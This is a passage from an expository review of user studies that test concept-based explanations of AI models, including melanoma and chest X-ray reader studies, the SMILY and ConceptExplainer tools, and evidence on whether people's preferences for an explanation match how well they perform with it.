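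The difference between the studies' results was also too small to need much explanation. In the full groups, people with concepts were two points more accurate than the label-only group on emails, and three or four points more accurate on sparrows. The only significant advantage in these groups was on emails the model got wrong, even though the email task was supposed to suit concepts less. If the main aim is to catch errors, the results give no clear reason to prefer the conditions of the sparrow study.

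The evidence for active editing is more direct, but participants chose whether to edit. A future experiment could randomly assign some participants to confirm or correct every concept before answering and others to only read the list. Comparing the full groups would show whether checking the concepts helps, without excluding people who didn't check them.

Even where the conditions held, people did little better than the model. With editable concepts, they were right on 83% of the sparrows, three points more than if they had always followed the model. The margin of error is also about three points, and the published tests compare the groups only with one another, so it is uncertain whether the full group outperformed the model. The 56 people who edited concepts outperformed the model more clearly, at 86%, but it is unknown how well they would have done with only the label.

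## Concept explanations for clinicians

Bogani and colleagues gave each kind of support to a different group of people. Clinicians are harder to recruit than online workers, so researchers often have the same clinicians work under several conditions. A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians interpret a set of medical images.

### Three readings of each case

In the most informative reader studies, clinicians judge cases under three conditions: unaided, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The first two conditions serve the same purpose as the unaided and label-only groups in earlier experiments. Since the AI's diagnosis is the same in the second and third conditions, any difference in clinicians' judgments between them should come from the explanation.

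Using the same people in every condition stops differences in skill from distorting the comparison. But people who see a case for the third time may remember it, and they may be more practised or more tired by then. Researchers can reduce these problems by leaving weeks between readings, or by using matched cases and varying the order of the conditions from person to person.

### A melanoma model that names its reasons

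*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-condition study in which 116 clinicians decided whether magnified photographs of the skin showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Furby and colleagues' dermatology experiment had 12 clinicians.

The model looks for characteristics that dermatologists already use, such as "grey patterns" and "thick reticular or branched lines". It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma characteristics. It is similar to a concept bottleneck model, but uses a fixed counting rule instead of learned weights. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same images.

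To train the model, 14 dermatologists named the characteristics in 3,611 images and marked where they were. The model learned to match both the names and the places. For the places, the researchers compared the model's heatmap for each characteristic with the area the dermatologists had marked:

overlap = 2 × shared area / (heatmap area + marked area)

If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 0.5. Training penalised the model for low overlap as well as for naming the wrong characteristics.

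Because a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, Chanda and colleagues displayed the name of each characteristic with an outline around the relevant region. They chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted said coloured heatmaps obscured the lesion.

The names of the characteristics may still be less informative than they look. The dermatologists who labelled the training images already knew each diagnosis and had to explain it, so a model trained on their labels could learn to output "grey patterns" partly because a lesion looks like a melanoma in other ways. The display could also be incomplete. When the model was not confident about any characteristic, participants saw only the one with the highest confidence, although a diagnosis of melanoma requires two.

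### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Each participant judged 15 images, one of which was a repeat. In the first phase they worked unaided, and also named and marked the characteristics they saw. At least two weeks later they judged the same images with the AI's diagnosis, and at least two weeks after that, with both the diagnosis and the explanation. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same.

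| | Unaided | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by about six points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The explanation added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Judging from the published statistics, the explanation's true effect is unlikely to be a gain of more than about three points.

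Agreement with the AI rose by a statistically significant 2.4 points when the explanation appeared. It rose more on wrong diagnoses, by 4.8 points, but the margin of error for that increase ran from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11. If the model was right on 81% of the images, these figures imply that clinicians followed about 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. The extra agreement would then have raised their accuracy by about 1.5 points where the model was right and lowered it by 0.9 points where it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made the AI somewhat more persuasive without helping clinicians tell its good advice from its bad.

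Even with explanations, the clinicians were about eight points less accurate than the model alone, but the scoring may understate their performance. They could answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", and the analysis treated both nevus answers as the same. A clinician who called a melanoma a nevus but chose to excise it was therefore marked wrong, even though the patient would have had it removed.

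Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the AI's, and both increases were statistically significant. On the ten-point scales, the published averages imply that confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The paper gives larger increases of 12% for confidence and 18% for trust, probably because it averages the percentage change for each image. With that method, one rating that doubles from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another that halves from 4 to 2 (−50%) average to a 25% increase, even though the average rating hasn't changed.

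Some of the increase may also have come from seeing the images again, since practice would probably have raised accuracy. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, and no control group saw the AI's diagnosis twice without an explanation. The explanation itself may therefore have contributed even less than 0.9 points.

The third phase also introduced together the concept names, the outlines, and whether the model had found "strong" or only "some" evidence, so the study can't separate their effects. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. That design would at least separate the effect of the concepts from that of the model's stated confidence.

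Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to take these images, tended to gain more from the explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanations were added. The technical terms may have confused them, or the fall may be due to chance, since a group that scores unusually well in one phase will often do worse in the next.

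### Do clinicians trust an AI that shares their reasons?

In the first phase, participants had named the characteristics they saw, so Chanda and colleagues could test whether clinicians trust the AI more when its reasons match their own. They used the overlap formula again, counting characteristics instead of pixels. If a clinician names two characteristics, the model's explanation lists three, and one is on both lists, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

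On images where the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was statistically significant but small (0.087). Overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how the trust ratings ranked. Clinicians' trust in a diagnosis depended far more on whether they agreed with it. The average rating was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed.

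Split by diagnosis, the correlation between shared reasons and trust was modest for melanomas (0.23) and slightly negative for nevi (−0.1). Chanda and colleagues suggest that the nevus result came from one explanation, "melanoma simulator", which means a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used it for most nevi, so the model used it often too, and many participants disagreed with it.

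The average overlap between the model's reasons and a clinician's was 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image. The researchers describe the model as strongly aligned with clinicians, but the overlap was low even among clinicians. Bogani and colleagues proposed that concepts help more when they are objective, and these characteristics may not be objective enough even for specialists. When the model names a characteristic that a dermatologist didn't see, the dermatologist can't be sure that the model is wrong.

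### Written explanations of chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested explanations written in ordinary sentences. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

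Each participant judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. Each condition used different X-rays to avoid repeated viewing, and the order of the conditions was random. The study had no unaided condition, so it can't show whether the advice itself helped.

The model first chose a finding and then wrote a sentence to support it, so the written explanations played no part in producing the finding, unlike the scores in a concept bottleneck model. The model had learned from radiologists' reports, so the sentence could describe the location, size and severity of an abnormality and vary in how certain it sounded. Users couldn't correct a detail in the explanation to see whether the finding would change.

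Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only the written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. With only the written explanation, they also agreed with the AI more often overall, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Kayser and colleagues conclude that written explanations lead to over-reliance, perhaps because they sound human and assertive.

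The effect also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically accurate, and the researchers divided the explanations into a better and a worse half. An explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, it might correctly describe a shadow in the left lung that the AI has attributed to the wrong disease. The researchers named the four combinations of right or wrong diagnosis and better or worse explanation as follows.

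| | Less accurate explanation | More accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

In the "misleading" cases, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong diagnosis when they saw a written explanation than when they saw none. In the "confusing" cases, the diagnosis was right, so their readiness to agree helped them, and they were 6.6 points more accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap.

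Showing the text and heatmap together worked best in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In these cases, participants were 7.1 points more accurate with both than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap alone. In the "misleading" and "confusing" cases, they were 3.9 points less accurate with both than with no explanation, though this could be due to chance (p = .06). Several of the study's differences were only just significant, and the main figures aren't corrected for the number of comparisons, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

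The "misleading" cases point to a limit of checking concepts. Suppose the melanoma model correctly detects two melanoma characteristics in a harmless mole. A dermatologist who checks them will find both, and may accept the wrong diagnosis of melanoma with more confidence. Checking concepts can expose detection errors, but not a wrong diagnosis based on correctly detected concepts.

Participants liked the written explanations best, ranking them first or second 78% of the time. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate. They spent an average of 43 seconds on an X-ray with text, compared with 36 seconds without an explanation.

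### Six studies of concepts in medical imaging

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 included heatmaps or similar methods and only six included concept explanations. They conclude that concept explanations show promise and may help where heatmaps fail. They also warn that most of the studies are small or methodologically weak, and the median number of clinicians was ten.

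The largest of the six studies is *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025). According to the review, 46 clinicians took part and judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. The system is a concept bottleneck model that checks whether an ultrasound image shows the right view for measuring a fetus's head, abdomen or thigh bone. It outlines the anatomy, then scores concepts such as symmetry and magnification, and uses those scores to judge the image.

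The 75% comes from ratings by clinicians at six hospitals, who looked at 12 example images of good and poor quality with the model's explanations and said whether each explanation was useful. The study also tested whether the model could pick good frames from recorded scans and whether its explanations were correct. Two experts judged them correct in 74% of cases. Bashir and colleagues didn't compare how well clinicians scanned with and without the explanations. The review places the study in its most advanced category, clinical deployment, but the model analysed recorded scans, so the clinicians who performed them weren't acting on its feedback.

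*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring clinical work. Seven radiologists took part, according to the review. The model finds suspicious areas on a scan and explains its classification using features from PI-RADS, the standard system for scoring how likely such an area is to be cancer. Experts confirmed that 80% of its explanations were accurate.

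With the system's help, non-expert readers were more confident about areas with the ambiguous score of 3 (4.1 versus 3.4 on a five-point scale) and read the scans 58 seconds faster. The paper's abstract reports no gain in accuracy, although Ud Din and colleagues credit the study with a positive effect on PI-RADS scoring. The abstract also doesn't mention a comparison with the AI's diagnosis alone, and without one, the gains in speed and confidence could have come from the diagnosis. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, quotes the researchers as suggesting that the display "may further help identify obvious misclassifications". Testing this would require measuring how often radiologists reject the model's mistakes with and without the features.

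The review contrasts this study with two others on prostate scans, in which ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly or became no better at finding lesions. It takes the contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters. But the radiologists who disliked the heatmaps complained mainly that the heatmaps marked the wrong places, and a concept explanation with the same fault might be just as unpopular.

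In a third study, *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked gastroenterologists for feedback. The review reports that the five participants preferred concepts to heatmaps, but the researchers concluded that the explanations were not fully ready to give doctors useful information in the clinic. The doctors may have preferred concepts and still found neither good enough to use.

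The review's tables also list two concept studies from 2020, one on melanoma by Gareau and colleagues and one on chest X-rays by Xie and colleagues. The review counts only the chest X-ray study as measuring decisions, and its main text gives no results for either. The sixth study is probably one by Gallée and colleagues (2024), in which six clinicians saw scores for named attributes along with prototypes. Their confidence rose for both correct and incorrect predictions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result among the failings of heatmaps, although the explanations were concepts and prototypes. The Gallée study is the only concept study they list as explicitly testing whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes.

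The six studies therefore provide more evidence that clinicians like concept explanations than that the explanations improve diagnosis. The review also leaves out the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, which had more than twice as many clinicians as the largest of the six and found no reliable gain in accuracy from the explanations.

### The same three steps with other explanations

Few studies of explainable AI in medical imaging test their explanations. Another review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, found that only 17 of 387 studies reported doing more than presenting an explanation to evaluate it. Two reader studies, one using heatmaps and the other prototypes, included all three conditions and can be compared with the melanoma results.

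In the heatmap study, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 scans. Ud Din and colleagues rate this study as one of the more reliable in their review. In the prototype study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, judging 65 in each condition.

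| Task | Explanation | Unaided | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma diagnosis | Named characteristics with outlines | 66.2% correct | 72.3% correct | 73.2% correct |
| Brain tumour grading | Heatmaps | 82.5% correct | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct |
| Fetal age | Prototypes | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days' error | 14.3 days' error |

In each study, most of the improvement came when participants saw the AI's prediction, and adding the explanation made no statistically significant further difference. Concept-based explanations did no better than heatmaps in this respect, though the tasks differ too much to rank the methods. Small average changes can also hide harmful changes to individual decisions. When an explanation led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time.

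The fetal-age study could most easily have missed a real benefit, because it had only ten participants. Judging by the published figures, the 1.4-day improvement has a margin of error of about five days. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same ten people completed every stage. A test that compared each person's results across stages might have detected a smaller effect.

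## Interactive tools for exploring a network's concepts

In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians saw only the characteristics the model had selected for each image. They couldn't look up other images with "grey patterns" or check how often the model found those patterns in harmless moles. Interactive tools let users browse concepts across classes, compare the example images behind each one, group or label concepts, and investigate a suspicion about the model. Many of these tools come from visual analytics, a field that designs interactive displays to help people analyse data.

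Some tools let users repair the concepts. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, which learns a concept from a small number of image patches that a user labels. The tool is meant for experts, and the researchers used it to examine a model that interprets road scenes for self-driving cars.

### A map of 1,211 concepts

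*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for people with no expertise in deep learning. For each class, the tool uses ACE to form ten concepts from pieces of 50 images, scores their influence on the class with TCAV, and drops those with no reliable influence. The researchers applied this to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 of those classes. The tool also groups similar concepts from different classes, so the snow behind huskies can be grouped with the snow behind wolves.

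The screen has three main panels. The left one shows the classes, the model's accuracy on each, and which ones it confuses. The right one shows every concept as a tile in a honeycomb, with borders around the groups. Clicking on a group and then on a concept shows the image patches behind it. Users can write a description of a group and change the number of groups. The middle panel has a card for each selected class, with lines connecting the concepts that the classes share. It also has a grid showing how each concept influenced the prediction for each image.

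### Tigers among the cats

Huang and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented user called Michael, who is not an AI expert. In one session, he starts with a map on which similar classes lie close together. He notices a red circle near the zebras and tigers; red indicates below-average accuracy. The circle contains "tabby" and "tiger cat", so he selects these two classes along with "tiger".

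Next, he opens a table of the model's mistakes. One cell is for 11 images labelled "tiger cat" that the model classified as "tiger". He clicks on it to see the images, and all 11 look to him like tigers, so the labels were wrong.

He then looks at the concepts for "tiger cat". Most have a negative influence, and many consist of patches with nothing obvious in common. The concept with the most negative influence shows tiger stripes. He opens images that contain the stripes and finds more mislabeled tigers, often small ones in the distance.

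Michael concludes that the stripes did not count in favour of "tiger cat" because they were too small for the model to detect. This is doubtful, because a TCAV score estimates how the output would change if an image had more of the concept, and that doesn't require the stripes to be large. A simpler explanation is that the model treats tiger stripes as evidence against "tiger cat". The tool doesn't let Michael test which explanation is right, for example by removing the stripes from a picture and running the model again.

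He also found the labelling error before looking at any concepts. A table of mistakes with clickable images would have been enough and would be much easier to build.

### Ten users and no answer key

Huang and colleagues tested the tool on nine graduate students in computer science and one data analyst, none of whom had expertise in deep learning. After some training, participants completed three tasks. In one, they judged which of a class's concepts were comprehensible and whether the concepts' influence made sense, for one class the model recognised well and one it recognised badly. In another, they compared two classes that the model confuses, such as police vans and ambulances. In the third, they described what the model had learned about seven kinds of vehicle. They then explored freely for at least ten minutes. Sessions lasted 86 minutes on average, and participants thought aloud as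 they worked.

The paper's evidence that the tool succeeded is largely self-reported. Judging from the published chart, nine of the ten participants gave the tool one of the top two ratings for being easy to understand, and six did so for being easy to use. The researchers had no comparison group and didn't publish a score for any task, and most of the questions had no single correct answer. They conclude that non-experts can reason effectively about a model with the tool, but the study mainly shows that people liked it and could form interpretations. It doesn't establish how many of those interpretations were right.

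The mislabelled tigers are an exception, because anyone can check them. Two participants noticed the problem without being told about it. One was puzzled by a stripe among the concepts for "tiger cat", looked at the images and realised that some showed tigers. A concept led this participant to the fault, which didn't happen in Michael's session.

Other participants got stuck. Some concepts had no visible theme, and four people had trouble connecting a concept with the part of the image it came from. Three found individual results counterintuitive. One asked why the model still misclassified some images when the concepts had a strong positive influence. This probably happened because a concept can raise the score for the correct class while another class still scores higher. The interface didn't explain this, so a user could easily conclude that the model or the concepts were broken.

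### Pathologists steer a search

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY ("Similar Medical Images Like Yours"), a tool that uses concepts to help pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, search for images. A pathologist submits an image of prostate tissue and receives similar images from earlier patients, along with those patients' diagnoses. The tool doesn't suggest a diagnosis itself.

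A network converts each image into a list of 128 numbers, and images with similar lists count as similar. To add a concept such as "fused glands", the researchers found its direction with the same technique as TCAV. Twenty labelled examples were enough to get close to the direction they found with all their labels. Each concept has a slider, which moves the search along its direction:

new query = original query + slider value × concept direction

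If a query had two numbers instead of 128, setting the slider to 0.5 would move it from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4) along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The tool then shows the images closest to the new point. Pathologists can also crop the image to the part that matters, or pick good results and ask for more like them.

Cai and colleagues first checked that the sliders worked. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from a slider rated how strongly a concept was present, on a scale of 1 to 7. The average was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it. A different pathologist, who saw the results but not the concept names, identified most of the four concepts correctly, but for "fused glands" also named three other concepts. ConceptExplainer's concepts had no comparable check.

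In the main study, 12 pathologists each assessed six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search that only ranked similar images. The two versions had neutral names, and the order varied.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Conventional search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
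| Would continue using it | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. But diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) and confidence did not differ significantly. Cai and colleagues describe this as an improvement "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", though they acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. With only 36 assessments per version, even a difference of 20 points could easily have gone undetected. The researchers had also chosen images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed, so the correct diagnosis may sometimes have been debatable.

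The conventional search had no sliders, no cropping and no way to ask for more results like a chosen one, so the study can't show how much of the improvement in ratings came from the concepts. The sliders did seem to make searching quicker. In the activity logs, pathologists typically took 15 seconds each time they adjusted a slider, compared with 86 seconds when they refined a search by choosing examples.

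### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

A tool can also start from the user's own hypothesis and provide evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending an answer. Tim Miller proposed this approach, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He hopes people will rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, applied the idea to skin images. The user uploads a photograph and selects one of seven diagnoses. The tool then outlines concepts in the photograph, shows five training images for each, and gives each concept a positive or negative number. This number is the weight of evidence:

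weight of evidence = log [P(concept | this diagnosis) / P(concept | any other diagnosis)]

Suppose the irregular pigmentation in a photograph is four times as likely with melanoma as with the other diagnoses, and the whitish veil is half as likely. With natural logarithms, the weights are +1.4 and −0.7. They add up to +0.7, which doubles the odds of melanoma. If all seven diagnoses were equally likely initially, the odds of melanoma rise from 1:6 to 2:6, and its probability from 14% to 25%. The evidence favours melanoma on balance, but it is still probably the wrong diagnosis. A user who looks only at the first hypothesis could miss this.

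Adding the weights in this way assumes that the concepts are independent. *Domain 2*, the published materials for a user study of the skin tool, lists seven concepts. Two of them are called "irregular pigmentation" and a third "dark irregular pigmentation". If all three respond to the same dark patch, a user who adds them up will count that patch three times. Another concept is hair. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues say a clinician should ignore hair even if it carries a high weight. That is easier when the concept has a name, but one version of the tool only numbers the concepts.

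*Visual Evaluative AI* reports tests of the model alone. On 140 images, a version with eight concepts was about as accurate as the original network, and using more than seven concepts brought no further improvement. This suggests that the evidence contains enough information for a good diagnosis, but people may not combine it as the model does.

*Domain 2* describes a user study that compares this tool with one that recommends a diagnosis. Participants try both versions, rate which is better on a scale from −5 to 5, and say in an interview whether they looked at the outlines or the weights. According to the tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, they also divide their confidence among the seven diagnoses. Researchers can compare this confidence with the true diagnoses, so the study doesn't have to depend on participants' opinions of the tools.

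Evidence is mixed on whether the general approach helps people. In *Towards the New XAI*, online participants judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price, using features such as age and location instead of visual concepts. Those who saw evidence for all three prices made better decisions and over-relied less than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence, though they under-relied slightly more. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

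The later study showed no evidence until participants asked for it, whereas the house-price experiments showed some by default. Asking for evidence takes effort, and some people may not bother. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. A tool for exploring concepts depends even more on users' willingness to explore.

### Larger collections to browse

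Sparse autoencoders give users far more to explore. These small networks are trained to split a larger network's activations into separate features, often many thousands of them. Feature browsers typically show the texts or images that activate each feature most strongly, often with an automatically written label. Users still have to decide what the examples have in common, as they did with ConceptExplainer, and a label can make a muddled feature look clearer than it is.

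*ExCritique* (2026) presents a tool for checking explanations written by models that answer questions about images. These explanations are sentences rather than concepts. Users can filter them by automatic quality scores and see how the tool calculated each score, which should help users find misleading scores as well as misleading explanations.

### Testing a tool for exploration

Exploration is hard to score because users choose their own questions. Of the papers that introduced ConceptExplainer, SMILY and Visual Evaluative AI, only the first two include a study of people using the complete tool. Neither study lists the tool's developers among the participants, though nine of ConceptExplainer's ten users were students at the university where three of its four developers worked. Only the SMILY study had a comparison condition and measured accuracy.

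Researchers could plant a feature or deliberately mislabel some images so that they know which faults participants should find. To test ConceptExplainer, they could give half of the participants the full tool and the other half a version with only the table of mistakes and the images. Comparing how many real faults and false alarms each group reported would show whether the concepts were worth the extra complexity.

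Accuracy scores would not capture much of what people revealed by talking. One participant's question about strongly influenced but misclassified images showed the developers that the influence scores were causing confusion, which a wrong answer alone would not have shown. Some pathologists, unsure whether an unexpected result was the algorithm's error or their own, used the search tools to test the algorithm by cropping out parts of the image. The researchers had not designed the tools for this.

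The pathologists' comments also revealed a possible source of overconfidence. Some felt reassured when refining a search brought up more and more images with the diagnosis they had in mind, though the increase came partly from their own requests for images like the ones they had picked. Cai and colleagues found no sign that this made diagnoses worse, but they warn of confirmation bias and suggest pointing out directions the user has not explored.

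Comments have weaknesses too, because people can't always say why they did something and researchers choose which remarks to publish. Activity logs can confirm some comments. Pathologists complained about having to flip through page after page of results in the conventional search, and the logs show that they viewed an average of 2.6 pages with it, compared with 0.4 with SMILY.

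## What people prefer and what improves their performance

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY to the conventional search, but their diagnoses were not detectably more accurate with it. Several other experiments also recorded both people's opinions of an explanation and how well they did with it, so we can check how often the two match.

### Ratings beside results

In an experiment on games, the explanations people preferred also seemed to improve their performance. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system that explains why a game-playing AI rejects a person's suggested plan. For example, the person asks why the character doesn't walk left instead of jumping over a skull, and the system answers that walking left works only if there is no skull on the left. To find this condition, the system lists the concepts that are absent when the move fails, samples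 situations in which the move succeeds, and drops any concept that is also absent from one of them.

Twenty students compared concept-based explanations with a message that only pointed out the failed move, and 19 found the concept explanation more useful. Another 20 compared explanations of why a suggested plan would cost more than the AI's. Of these, 16 chose the concept version according to the paper's main table, but 14 according to its appendix. The discrepancy matters because, if people had no preference, 14 or more would choose the concept version about 6% of the time, and 16 or more would do so less than 1% of the time.

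In a separate test, 48 other students played a puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When a push failed, 23 of them read which condition was missing, while 25 saw a heatmap that highlighted an area including the switch. The first group finished in 43.8 seconds on average and the second in 134.2. So the type of explanation that people preferred also helped players, but each test compared it with a different alternative. Sreedharan and colleagues did not test whether the plainer message would have helped players just as much.

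Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a closer match between preference and performance. People who solved mazes with an AI placed more value on the type of explanation that helped other participants catch the AI's mistakes. The table compares these results with those of earlier experiments.

| Experiment | What people preferred or trusted | What they did better | Did the two move together? |
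|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, explanation or none (Buçinca and colleagues) | Trusted the AI more with an explanation | Judged more plates correctly with one | Yes |
| Food advice, two explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | Preferred the ingredient list | Resisted wrong advice better with similar plates | No, opposite |
| Scenes, by number of concepts (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | Mostly preferred 16 concepts or fewer | Recognised more concepts in short lists, but predicted no better | Partly |
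| Black border (Achtibat and colleagues) | Found the CRP concepts least clear | Detected the border's influence best with them | No, opposite |
| Sparrows (Bogani and colleagues) | Editors rated the model lower on one question | Editors named more birds correctly than people with only the label | No, but people chose whether to edit |
| Melanoma (Chanda and colleagues) | Felt more trust and confidence with explanations | No reliable gain in accuracy | No |
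| Chest X-rays (Kayser and colleagues) | Liked written explanations best | Did worse with them than with heatmaps when the AI was wrong | No, opposite |
| Tissue images (Cai and colleagues) | Preferred SMILY | No detectable gain in accuracy | No |
| Games (Sreedharan and colleagues) | Preferred concept explanations | Finished a puzzle faster with them | Yes, in separate tests |
| Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Valued highlighted paths above written directions | Followed fewer wrong suggestions with highlighted paths | Yes |

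Counting the rows would be misleading because the experiments differ in size and some, such as the SMILY study, could easily have missed a real gain. The two rows on food are more informative because they come from the same experiment. Average trust was 3.56 on a five-point scale with explanations and 3.17 without them, and accuracy was also higher with them. But when people compared the two explanations, most preferred the one that left them worse at resisting wrong advice, though the two worked about equally well on correct advice. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated the experiment with almost the same design. In this task, people gave higher ratings with explanations, which did help them, but their ratings were a poor guide to which explanation to use.

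### What users of a bird app wanted

In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, to find out why people like some explanations more than others. The participants ranged from beginners to ornithologists. They looked at one correct identification and two mistakes the app had made, each with four mock-up explanations: a heatmap, similar photographs, a list of scored concepts, and prototypes.

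Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as a favourite. People liked both prototypes and concepts because they break a bird into parts, as birders do when they teach one another. Prototypes also had the advantage of showing where each part was in the user's own photograph. Concepts were also popular, but four participants found them overwhelming or unattractive, and one said they tuned out when there were too many numbers. Others said concepts such as "long beak" were too general and wanted the terms birders use. Many complained that the heatmaps just highlighted the whole bird.

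The interviews didn't measure whether any of these explanations helped. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed the explanations themselves. Their prototypes probably matched the photographs more sensibly than a real model's would. When Davoodi and colleagues showed people real matches from ProtoPNet, participants accepted only about 40% of them. So people may like the idea of a prototype explanation more than they would like the ones current models produce.

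In the HIVE studies, Kim and colleagues asked how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Participants entered how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over the one they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2% for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9% for self-driving cars. The paper gives these margins as percentages, but they are presumably percentage points, since participants entered an accuracy. If the model with explanations were 80% accurate, the average participant would then want the other to reach 86.2% for the low-risk use.

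Participants answered this question after learning their scores on the main task, so a disappointing result didn't stop them from valuing explanations. But the choice was hypothetical. Someone who always follows the model would make about 11 more mistakes in every 100 decisions if they gave up 10.9 points of accuracy, and the explanations would have to help them catch at least that many. HIVE's participants accepted about 60% of wrong predictions. At that rate, they would catch only 8 of the 20 mistakes that a model with 80% accuracy makes in 100 decisions, and they would also reject some of its correct answers.

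### Why people like explanations that don't help them

Familiar words may make people feel they understand an explanation. A birder who reads "white eyebrow" knows what the phrase means, but can't tell from it whether the model detected the eyebrow correctly or how much the eyebrow affected the prediction. HIVE's participants, for example, overestimated how well they understood the method they had used.

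An explanation can also look like evidence that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the plates of food. One said that if the AI recognised a steak, it must know "more about steak fat than I do". This participant took the ingredient list, which showed that the AI could recognise steak, as proof that it could also do the different task of estimating fat. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

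The third explanation is that checking takes effort. This may be why people preferred the similar plates in the simulation version of the food task but the ingredient list in the decision version. In the simulation version, where they couldn't skip the explanations, they found the ingredient list more mentally demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people in the decision version avoided checking the ingredients, and perhaps thought the AI more competent because its explanation looked demanding. This is a guess, because the study didn't measure mental effort in the decision version.

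The think-aloud sessions offer some support for this idea. The 11 participants were making decisions, yet eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simulation test. Talking through each choice may have made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skipped. But with so few participants, the result could also be due to chance.

### When checking is worth the effort

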